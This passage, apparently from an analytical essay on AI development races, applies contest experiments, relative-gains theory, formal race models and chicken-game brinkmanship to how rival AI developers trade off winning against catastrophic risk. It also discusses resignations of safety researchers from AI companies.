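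Error is the main rival explanation for overbidding. Players who bid partly at random will bid more when they have more to spend. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, the equilibrium bid was 22.5 tokens. Students who could spend up to 60 tokens bid 29.3 on average, and those who could spend only 40 bid 21.0. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed the 30 studies and found that overbidding was about 45 percentage points higher when people played only once, which suggests that inexperience contributes. But all the one-shot results came from the United States, and they lacked the data to give larger studies more weight.

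*Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* reports that overbidding fell by 11 to 16 per cent when participants earned their stake instead of receiving it as a gift. Some students may also bid for a worthless prize only because they think the experimenter expects it.

Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, compared the explanations in a single group of 184 students. The students bid for a prize of $8, and 79 per cent bid more than the $2 equilibrium. The average bid was $3.62, which reduced their expected earnings from $2 each to 38 cents. When the prize was $0, 47 per cent still bid. Students who gave up money in a separate task to stay ahead of a partner also tended to bid more, but the correlation was only 0.19.

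Sheremeta also gave the students three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, as a measure of impulsiveness. Those who got all three right bid $2.56 on average, while those who got none right bid $4.38. When he analysed all the measures together, the puzzle scores predicted bidding, but the zero-prize bids and the wish to stay ahead no longer did. This weakens the case for joy of winning but doesn't rule it out, because impulsive people may enjoy winning more. If so, adjusting for impulsiveness hides part of the effect.

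These results give a rough upper limit for r. When both players care about each other's earnings, the equilibrium bid is (1 + r) times a quarter of the prize. If this concern explained all the overbidding in the 2016 experiment, r would be about 0.81. Error must account for some of the overbidding, perhaps most. But even an r one-sixth as large would make the leader refuse the slowdown.

### When states mind each other's gains

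States may care about a rival's gains because of security rather than pride. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal theorists had underestimated how hard it is for states to cooperate without an authority above them. A partner might turn its gains into power and later use that power against them. Grieco concluded that a state will reject even an agreement that would benefit it greatly if it expects its partner to benefit more.

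He expressed this as

utility = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

This leads to the same decisions as the earlier formula when r equals k / (1 + k). Lieshout (1992) noticed in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula is more favourable to cooperation than Grieco's conclusion. If a state stands to gain 25 and its partner 60, a state with a k of 0.7 has a utility of 0.5 and should accept. With a k of 0.8, its utility is −3 and it should refuse.

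Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without an agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. A possible AI catastrophe resembles a common enemy because it threatens both sides. It encourages agreement more when the danger is large and the agreement would reduce it substantially.

The number of competitors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but does much less harm when there are more states. If the leading developer has four rivals and compares itself with their average, a trade agreement that gives the leader 1 point and one rival 8 raises that average by only 2. At an r of 0.25, this subtracts half a point from the leader's 1-point gain, so the leader still benefits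 and accepts.

A slowdown in AI is less likely to benefit from this effect, because rivals that didn't join would also become safer and could catch up while the others held back. A leader that cares about being first will also compare itself with its closest rival rather than with the average. If the United States and China are the only serious contenders, Snidal's two-state case applies.

Robert Powell questioned whether states care about relative gains in themselves. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains that he treated this concern as varying with how threatened states are. If a rival could use its gains to attack at little loss to itself, even a state with no interest in rank must worry about those gains. When fighting would do the attacker more harm than good, the worry fades and cooperation becomes feasible. An essay on the website E-IR draws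 the same conclusion.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), an exchange with his critics, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds that when two states divide something, such as territory, one side's gain is the other's loss, whether or not they care about rank. Likewise, only one developer can be first in AI, but all of them can benefit from a lower risk of extinction. So an agreement is easier to reach if it reduces that risk and changes the odds of winning as little as possible.

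If Powell is right, governments could make a slowdown more acceptable by making a lead in AI less useful for attack, for example through better cyber defences. This would reassure a government that feared for its security, but it would do little to persuade a leader who simply hated to lose.

### The race to the Moon

The Apollo programme shows how much a government will pay for prestige. President John F. Kennedy was looking for a race that the United States could win, and had not yet decided what its goal should be. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, Kennedy began a memo to his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, by asking whether the country had "a chance of beating the Soviets" with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon or a landing there. He also asked whether any other space programme promised dramatic results and a chance to win.

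In a report to Johnson that May, NASA head James Webb and defence secretary Robert McNamara recommended choosing space projects that would enhance "national prestige". They classed lunar exploration as neither military nor scientific, but described it as part of the Cold War.

In a meeting that Kennedy taped in November 1962, NASA's administrator, James Webb, wanted the agency to aim for a broad lead in space, but Kennedy insisted that the Moon landing came first. "I'm not that interested in space," he told Webb. He said that the expense was wrecking the budget, and that the only justification for doing it this way was to beat the Soviets after starting behind them.

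NASA's budget rose to more than 4 per cent of federal spending in 1966, and the agency later put the cost of Apollo at about $25 billion, or roughly $250 billion in 2020 dollars. The Soviet leadership didn't approve a crewed Moon landing until August 1964, so for the first three years the United States was racing a country that hadn't formally committed to one.

Kennedy hoped that prestige would bring influence, especially in newly independent countries that were choosing between the American and Soviet systems. Apollo is therefore weak evidence that he enjoyed winning for its own sake, and better evidence that leaders may spend enormous sums to be first at something that doesn't interest them much in itself.

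Kennedy was also open to sharing the Moon landing with the Soviet Union, even though the two countries were racing for prestige. In a speech to the United Nations in September 1963, he proposed a joint expedition. He may have wanted better relations, lower costs or credit for making the offer. He was killed two months later, and Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent.

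Apollo endangered astronauts who had volunteered, but it did not endanger humanity. After a fire killed three of them during a ground test in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crew for 20 months. It still met its deadline of landing on the Moon by the end of 1969. The programme shows that a government will spend heavily on prestige, but not that it would risk extinction for it.

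### What drives the leaders of AI companies

Students who bid a few dollars aren't a good guide to people who run companies worth hundreds of billions. A chief executive has advisers and months to think, and careful thought should reduce overbidding if Sheremeta's puzzle results apply to executives. But building the first superintelligence would bring far more admiration than a student could win in a laboratory.

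People who reach the top of an industry may also be unusually keen to win. In a knockout contest in Sheremeta's 2010 experiment, the winners of the first stage met in a final. The equilibrium bid in the final was 30 tokens, but the finalists bid 47.2 on average. In extra sessions with 24 students, a computer chose the first-stage bids at random, so eager bidders were no more likely than others to reach the final, and the average bid there fell to 35.3. The first stage had selected people who bid more, and competition for investors and customers may do the same among AI companies.

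Direct evidence of these motives in AI leaders is scarce. In February 2023, when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He wanted people to see his rival under pressure, but he was also promoting a product, and the remark doesn't show that he would accept extra danger to beat Google.

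OpenAI's founders had trouble reading each other's motives. In the September 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk about an AGI dictatorship, they also told Sam Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. If close colleagues couldn't tell, outsiders should be cautious about inferring motives from speeches and interviews.

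Money, power and a sincere belief in one's own company can all produce the same behaviour as a wish for status. A better test would be to offer leaders two slowdowns that reduced risk equally, one that kept every company's relative position the same and one that let rivals catch up. Leaders who accepted only the first would care about their lead, although they might want it for security or profit. To isolate status, the offer would also have to protect them against losing either. Nobody seems to have offered AI company leaders such a choice.

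### Prestige for holding back

People who want status will hold back if others admire restraint. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb. He later campaigned against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

In the slowdown example, the leader refuses by a margin of one point, so it would accept if it valued public praise for slowing down at more than one point. If the follower received the same praise, the leader would count a quarter of the follower's gain as a loss, and the praise would have to be worth more than about 1.33 points to each. That is still small compared with the 20 points that separate first place from second. Small honours can therefore change a close decision, but they won't persuade someone who expects to lose most of a large lead.

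Contest experiments offer some evidence that people who want to win against a stranger may behave quite differently towards someone whose good opinion they want. According to Sheremeta's survey, participants bid less when they could see photographs of each other, and pairs who could talk before bidding usually agreed to bid almost nothing. The second result isn't a clean test of status, because talking lets people coordinate as well as seek approval.

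AI companies have some reason to compete for a reputation for safety. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts safer practices and others copy them to avoid looking worse. This can work for practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing test results, but it works less well when outsiders can't measure the danger, because a company can earn praise for its promises while it continues to race.

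A developer also earns more honour for restraint if it could have won. People may see a pause by a clear leader as responsible, but take a pause by a company in third place as a sign that it couldn't keep up. Followers who care about status therefore have less to gain from pausing than the leader does, unless they can pause together with the leader and share the credit.

Rotblat waited half a century for his prize, while a company that releases the most capable model gets attention within hours. Praise for restraint could compete with that attention only if it came quickly and from people whose opinion AI leaders value, such as other researchers.

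## How differing values keep a race going when beliefs agree

A developer who badly wants to win can lead other developers to take more risk, even if those developers dislike the risk and everyone agrees on its size. Polborn's model of competing developers shows how large this effect can be.

### Why everyone follows the most eager developer

In Polborn's model, each developer chooses an amount x by which to loosen the restrictions on its AI. A looser system is more powerful and so more likely to win, but loosening beyond some level will cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where that level is, but everyone agrees on F(x), the probability that x exceeds it. The least restrained system determines the risk for everyone, whether or not its developer wins.

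If there is no catastrophe, a developer's chance of winning is

x^α / (the sum of x^α over all developers)

Decisiveness, or α (alpha), is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With two developers, the one whose x is 5 per cent higher wins 54 per cent of the time when α is 3 and 81 per cent when α is 30.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every developer, surviving but losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π. So π is the value of winning, and developers differ in nothing else. A developer with a π of 0.1 would accept up to a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory, and one with a π of 0.01 would accept 1 per cent. Each developer tries to maximise

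(1 − F) × chance of winning × π − F

where F is the risk from the least restrained system.

Suppose an eager developer has loosened its system to a level that carries a 6.7 per cent risk, and a cautious rival has loosened its own half as much. The cautious developer still faces the full 6.7 per cent risk, and at an α of 3 it has only an 11 per cent chance of winning. Matching its rival would raise that chance to 50 per cent without increasing the risk. Even a developer that cares very little about winning would prefer that, so both end up at the same level.

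That level depends on whoever most wants to win, because the most eager developer is the last to decide that going further isn't worth the extra risk. Polborn works out an example in which risk rises in proportion to x. With N developers, and with π now standing for the highest value of winning among them, the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

| Developers | Highest value of winning | Risk at an α of 3 | Risk at an α of 30 |
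|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 32% |

At an α of 3, two developers who both value winning at 0.01 run a risk of 0.7 per cent. If one of them values it at 0.1 instead, the risk is 6.7 per cent, the same as if both did. The race leaves even the more eager developer worse off. Its expected utility is −0.02, so it would rather lose to its rival in a world without the risk.

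This model also applies to the earlier actors. Actor A's value of winning was about 0.17, and B's was 0.67 if B thinks as badly of losing as A does. At an α of 3, two developers like A would end up at a risk of about 10 per cent, although neither would accept more than 4.8 per cent if it had no rival. If B replaced one of them, the risk would be 27 per cent.

All these figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions, because no developer becomes safer by restoring restrictions alone. When α is high enough, this is the only equilibrium, however little the developers care about winning.

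### Why two competitors can be worse than five

In Polborn's model, a race between two or more developers is safer when there are more of them. With two equal developers and an α of 3, a developer that loosens its system by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points. With five, the same step adds only 0.48 points, because the developer has four others to beat. Its loss from a catastrophe is almost the same in both cases, since it dies regardless of how many others do. Each of the five therefore stops loosening its system sooner than either of the two would. The exception is a single developer, which would take no risk because it would win anyway.

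This holds only if the newcomers value winning no more than the developers already racing. If one of the five valued winning at 0.2, the risk would be 8.5 per cent, higher than with two developers and a top value of 0.1. In the model, five systems at the same level are also no more dangerous than one, because they all share the same unknown breaking point. If each system had a separate chance of going wrong, each extra developer would add some risk.

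### When a cautious developer can stay behind

Loosening restrictions costs nothing in Polborn's main model, but he also considers a version in which x is an expensive activity, such as investment in the technology. A developer that is behind has to pay for each step towards catching up, and if it values winning much less than its rival does, it stops short of the rival's level. The most eager developer still determines the risk, but the high cost may keep that developer from going to the extreme.

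Which version is more realistic depends on what a company is deciding. Training a larger model is very expensive, so a cautious company might let a rival outspend it. But it has more reason to copy a rival that cuts a month of safety tests, because doing so saves money.

The order of decisions also matters. Polborn assumes that developers choose at the same time, but adds that taking turns would lead them to the least dangerous equilibrium. If they can't revise their choices, the result can be safer still. Suppose α is again 3, and an eager developer values winning at 0.1 while a cautious one values it at 0.01. If the eager developer must choose first, it stops at a risk of about 0.7 per cent, because it knows that its rival would match any further loosening and cancel the advantage. If the cautious developer goes first and commits to a level with a 1 per cent risk, the eager one stops at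 about 2.2 per cent, which already gives it a 91 per cent chance of winning.

So one developer's restraint can reduce the risk if that developer can bind itself. Otherwise, it would be tempted to catch up as soon as its rival had settled on 2.2 per cent, and the rival would expect this. AI companies can usually rewrite their own safety rules, so for now it seems fairly realistic to assume that nobody can commit.

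### When only the winner's safety counts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume instead that only the winning team can cause a disaster. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

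A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formulas with μ at 1, so a team can gain as much from dropping all safety as from having the greatest capability instead of the least.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
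|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity raises the risk because it is the only reason to care who wins. More teams usually raise the risk too, the opposite of Polborn's result. A team that cuts its own safety by one percentage point suffers for it only if it wins. With two equal teams, that happens half the time, but with five, only a fifth of the time, so each team is more willing to be careless. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a developer suffers the full effect of its own carelessness even when it loses.

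Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader always wins, but it has to cut safety enough to stop the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 40 per cent when enmity is 0.5, but only 20 per cent when enmity is 1. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and the race is dangerous if every team happens to be weak. This is worse than full knowledge at an enmity of 0.5, but at an enmity of 1, full knowledge is more dangerous if capability counts for more. At that enmity, with two teams and a μ of 2, the risk is 42 per cent with full knowledge and 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability.

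These results about information depend partly on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the trailing team win sometimes. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, because some teams learn that they are far apart and compete less. In this model, a race is also more dangerous when the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's.

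Every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same enmity, so the model can't show whether one hostile team would lead the others to race. It does assume that only the winner's system is dangerous, which means a careful and capable developer can protect everyone by winning. Polborn's model rules this out because any developer's system can cause a catastrophe. Polborn's assumption looks closer to recent experience. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points to serious incidents that year involving models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks it was partly luck that OpenAI's was the worse one.

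### Leaders and laggards

Two actors with the same values may also take different risks because one is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a shared disaster, so e again measures enmity.

A state that is far behind waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. A state that is only moderately hostile to the leader also waits while it is behind. But a very hostile state that is not far behind will gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at less risk, so a close race can be safer than one in which it trails. When hostility is lower, the laggard becomes dangerous only once it has caught up, so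 a gap is safer than a close race.

This complicates Anthropic's argument that a large American lead over China would make AI safer. The lead would make China less likely to gamble only if China didn't mind losing much or was too far behind for a gamble to work. If China was hostile and close enough for a gamble to work, the lead could make it more reckless.

Safety research can backfire in this model, as it can in Binder's, because a small improvement in safety may lead states to deploy a technology they had been holding back, which may raise the total risk.

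Some experimental evidence suggests that people's choices in a race depend more on their rivals than on their own attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

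The amount of risk players accepted in a separate choice of gambles didn't predict how often they made unsafe moves, and they didn't behave differently when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60. But the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, so someone should repeat the test. The game also differs from Polborn's model because each player's risk was private, so a cautious player became safer by holding back. Many followed their opponents anyway. This doesn't show that values are unimportant, because the gambles measured tolerance for ordinary financial risk and nobody measured how much the players wanted to win. Players who began with an unsafe move went on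 making more of them, so they differed in some lasting way that the gambles didn't measure.

### One willing actor is enough

The most eager actor can decide for everyone even when there is no prize for being first. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can carry out a plan alone. Each person estimates the plan's value without bias but with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. In their example, one person would mistakenly carry out a harmful plan about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

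The same arithmetic applies when people differ in values instead of making errors. Suppose ten developers agree that a system carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Nine would accept a risk of no more than 5 per cent, and the tenth, who has B's values, would accept up to 33 per cent. The tenth builds the system, even though the average of their thresholds is below 8 per cent. If one developer in ten has B's values, the chance that at least one such developer is present is 52 per cent among seven developers and 88 per cent among twenty. This is a reason to doubt that more competitors would make AI safer, although they do in Polborn's model.

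Differences in values are harder to correct than errors. People who make different errors can share their evidence, and someone who learns that nobody else would go ahead has good reason to suspect a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case with four people, each should act only if the plan looks at least one standard deviation better than its expected value. B has no such reason for doubt, since B already knows that the others refuse because they want different things, and their refusal gives B no new evidence about the danger.

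Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people who still disagree could let the group decide, such as by majority vote, and "comply in action, defy in thought." This could work for differences in values if the eager actor cares enough about the group to accept losing the vote. But Bostrom and colleagues note a problem with limiting the vote to those able to carry out the plan. Some people may be unable to do so because they thought the plan was a bad idea and never prepared. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would exclude everyone who had refused to start one.

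### Who leaves and who stays

Similarly, if cautious employees leave a company and less cautious people replace them, the company may become more willing to take risks without anyone changing their mind.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September 2026, had done research to make models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which suggests he was sincere. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.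 But he stayed at the company and believed it was trying its best.

People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the difference this time was that important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, also draws attention to the colleague who agreed and stayed.

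However, Coxon and Hubinger may share the same values and disagree about how much good a worried employee can do. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why Are Top AI Researchers Starting to Desert Their Own Companies?"), a 2026 post on the Chinese blog 不懂经, summarises New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, others objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better elsewhere. They had known about the danger when they joined, and some had joined because of it. Their trust in the companies and their leaders changed later, and such trust is mostly a matter of belief.

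A company can still become less cautious when such people leave, whatever their reasons, because it loses employees who object to its pace. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and called for laboratories to be run like nuclear plants. A few prominent departures don't show how the staff as a whole is changing. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people who work in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development. That fits with eager people staying, but these workers may also have come to like AI by working on it, or want to protect their jobs.

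Yoshua Bengio wants many more people to leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he accepts that employees have better information and more resources than outsiders, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects each company's belief that it must be first because only it would use AI morally. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio has an interest in people leaving, since he hopes some of them will join LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

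Critics of such appeals reply that leaving makes things worse. A large company can replace one researcher, and the replacement may be nearly as skilled but much less worried. If thousands of cautious people had left years ago, the companies might now disclose fewer incidents and resist regulation more. Although Benton left, he too says safety researchers fear that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

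Others answer that safety work can speed up the race. Training models on human ratings began partly as a way to make them safer, and it also made chatbots useful enough to attract customers and investors. Someone who stays to work on such methods may therefore help the company more than a replacement would.

The race models suggest that the effect of resignations on risk depends on which company people leave. Polborn's two developers value winning at 0.1 and 0.01, with an α of 3. If resignations at the cautious company raised its value of winning from 0.01 to 0.05, the risk would remain 6.7 per cent, because its rival would still be more eager. If resignations at the eager company raised its value from 0.1 to 0.15, the risk would rise to 9.5 per cent. Cautious people would then do the most good at the most eager company, provided it listened to them. If only the winner's safety counts, they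 would do the most good at whichever company is most likely to win.

People seem to move in the opposite direction. Antonin writes that Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying catastrophic risks from AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. If cautious people gather at the company that looks safest, its rivals have fewer employees who object. The most eager company could then become more eager, even if the industry employed as many cautious people as before.

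People who leave can also influence companies from outside. Coxon's post received more than 115 million views, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days, heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed some of them, so his resignation may not be the main reason for their call. Still, he would have struggled to reach so many people had he stayed as one researcher among many. Later resignations will probably attract less attention, but each will still remove a cautious person from the company.

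## Whether it pays to appear reckless in a game of chicken over AI

In Polborn's model, when one developer badly wants to win, its rivals match the risks it takes. In other situations rivals may give up instead, so a developer might gain by seeming more eager to win, or less afraid of disaster, than it is. One such situation is a game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants the other to yield, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome.

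### What a reckless reputation is worth

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, and disaster follows only if both race. The numbers show what each combination is worth to the developer choosing between the rows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 2 |
| Race | 4 | 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one developer races and the other holds back. Each would rather be the one that races, and the game doesn't determine which one does. In a third equilibrium, neither can predict whether the other will race. If the rival races with probability q, the expected payoff is 3(1 − q) + 2q, or 3 − q, for holding back and 4(1 − q) for racing. These payoffs must be equal in this equilibrium, so q is one-third. Both developers therefore race one time in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2.67.

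Now suppose everyone knows that one developer values disaster at 2.5 instead of 0, perhaps because its leaders would be fairly content with an AI successor. It will race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 rather than 2 if the rival races. An ordinary rival will then hold back, which gets it 2 rather than 0. The reckless developer gets 4 and no disaster occurs. An ordinary developer that could pass for a reckless one would also get 4, which is 1.33 more than it could otherwise expect.

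A developer pretending to be reckless needn't be very convincing. Its rival does better by holding back once it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that the developer will race. If the payoff from disaster were −97 instead of 0, a chance of just over one in a hundred would be enough. In theory, then, when the possible disaster is extinction, a developer could benefit greatly from even slight doubt about its sanity.

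The advantage disappears if both developers are reckless. Two developers that valued disaster at 2.5 would both race, although each would prefer the payoff of 3 from both holding back.

### Pretending and binding

A developer that only pretends to be reckless can still stop. It could also bind itself, so that it couldn't stop even if it wanted to. Binding is the stronger move if only one side does it and the other finds out in time, but the results change when both sides try:

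| What both developers do | Value to each | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend, and each believes the other | 3 | 0% |
| Pretend, and neither believes the other | 2.67 | 11% |
| Decide separately whether to bind themselves | 2.4 | 20% |
| Bind themselves | 0 | 100% |

If two developers both pretend convincingly to be reckless, each frightens the other into holding back, which is the best outcome they can share. If neither is convincing, they face the same game as if neither had pretended.

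In the third row, each developer decides whether to bind itself without knowing the other's decision, and both then learn what the other did. Binding is worth 4 if the other developer hasn't done it and 0 if it has. The developers are indifferent when each binds itself 40 per cent of the time. Both race 20 per cent of the time: 16 per cent when both have bound themselves, and 4 per cent when neither has. Having the option to bind themselves therefore nearly doubles the risk and leaves both developers worse off.

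Pretending to be reckless is safer only if the pretender stops in time. INFORMS's *Budgets and brinksmanship* (2011) describes a driver who learns that an opponent will swerve two seconds before impact, and so can win by planning to swerve at 1.9 seconds. Each driver therefore hides how far they will go and tries to go slightly further than the other, until the brakes no longer work. The opponent may also really be mad, and a driver can't rule that out until the game is over.

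AI developers don't know when it becomes too late to stop. Suppose two developers are only pretending to be reckless, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of stopping too late. In a game of chicken between drivers, one driver's swerve saves both, so they crash only if both are late, a 1 per cent chance. If either developer could cause a catastrophe alone, the risk is 19 per cent.

### Schelling and Ellsberg on threats

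The economist Thomas Schelling and the strategist Daniel Ellsberg developed much of this theory to explain how a government could credibly threaten nuclear war. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that some governments bluff, while others make sincere threats but change their minds when the time comes. When Churchill said Britain would fight on the beaches, nobody doubted him or thought he had first calculated whether it was worth it. But many territories aren't worth a war, so a threat to fight for them needs something more to make it credible. A threat to keep racing at the risk of extinction does too, for the same reason.

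Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* describes two of Schelling's solutions to the game of chicken. A driver can throw the steering wheel out of the car, which works if the other driver sees it and hasn't done the same. The second is a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling imagined two people roped together on a clifftop. Neither would deliberately jump, but one can intimidate the other by dancing so close to the edge that both might fall.

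In the developers' game, such a threat can be much milder than a promise of certain disaster. Suppose one developer says that if its rival races, it will respond with an action that has a probability r of causing disaster, and will give way if disaster doesn't follow. Racing is then worth 4(1 − r) to the rival, which is less than 3 when r is above 25 per cent. When r is 25 per cent, carrying out the threat reduces the developer's own payoff from 2 to 1.5, whereas racing would reduce it to 0. This smaller loss makes the threat easier to believe. But to deter a rival that values disaster at 2.5, r would have to be above 67 per cent.

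A crisis can involve many such steps, with each side deciding after each one whether to go on. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis this way, as a game of chicken played over time.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, starts from the fact that carrying out most threats would hurt the threatener. He lists four ways to make such a threat plausible. The threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the threatener's rational choice would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that Hitler succeeded by actually being irrational.

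In another lecture that month, on the political uses of madness, Ellsberg distinguished two kinds of madness (quoted in McManus 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*). One is unpredictability, which makes a victim think the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is a predictable pursuit of unusual goals, such as total victory whatever the losses. The developer that values disaster at 2.5 has the second kind. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave, not to recommend the tactic.

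### How a small doubt becomes a reputation

People can also earn a reputation for recklessness through their actions. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, consider a monopolist that faces possible competitors one after another. If a competitor enters, the monopolist can give way and get 0, or start a price war and get −1. If the competitor stays out, the monopolist gets more than 1. The competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1.

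If everyone knows these payoffs, the monopolist can't scare anyone off. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, because there are no later ones to deter. The second-last competitor knows this and so has nothing to fear either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first.

The result changes if competitors think there is even a tiny chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist will then fight early on, because giving way once would prove that it was ordinary and lead the remaining competitors to enter. With n competitors left, the next one stays out if it thinks the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting is above bⁿ. When b is one-half, b¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024, so a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten remain.

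Kreps and Wilson then make the monopolist unsure whether the competitor is tough too. If the same competitor can enter repeatedly, both firms have a reputation to protect. In each round, each firm has only a small chance of giving in, so they can end up in a long price war even though both are almost certain to lose money at first.

AI companies could build a reputation for recklessness while their systems are still too weak to end the world, for instance by releasing models before testing them properly. But in Kreps and Wilson's model, a monopolist that is only bluffing about its willingness to fight becomes more likely to give way towards the end, because it has fewer future competitors to deter. If the race to superintelligence has one decisive round, rivals would have the most reason to call a developer's bluff in that round, when a mistake would do the most harm.

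### Leaders who seemed mad

The tactic's best-known name, the "Madman Theory", comes from Richard Nixon, who, according to his chief of staff, wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war". In 1969, as Lawfare recounts, he raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces to make the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's patron, think he was desperate enough to risk nuclear war. A review of the research posted by Tufts University reports that Nixon's attempts won no concessions. As vice-president, he had faced the tactic himself when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made threats over Berlin. Nixon was impressed by the threats but correctly judged them a bluff, and American forces stayed in the city.

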